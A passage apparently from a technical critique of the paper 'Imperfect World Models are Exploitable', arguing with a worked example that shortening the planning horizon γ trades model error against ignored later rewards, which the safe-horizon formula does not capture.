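But lowering γ changes the objective as well as the models' rankings of the policies. If the owner's true discount factor is 0.9 and p is 0.8, running hot is still worth only 3.57, compared with 4 for running cool. The models all rank running hot first because a shorter horizon leaves out most of the reward lost after a breakdown. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues that planners should use a shorter horizon when data are scarce. That can be good advice when the estimates are poor enough, but the planner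 has to weigh the smaller model error against the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the safe-horizon formula measures only the model error.
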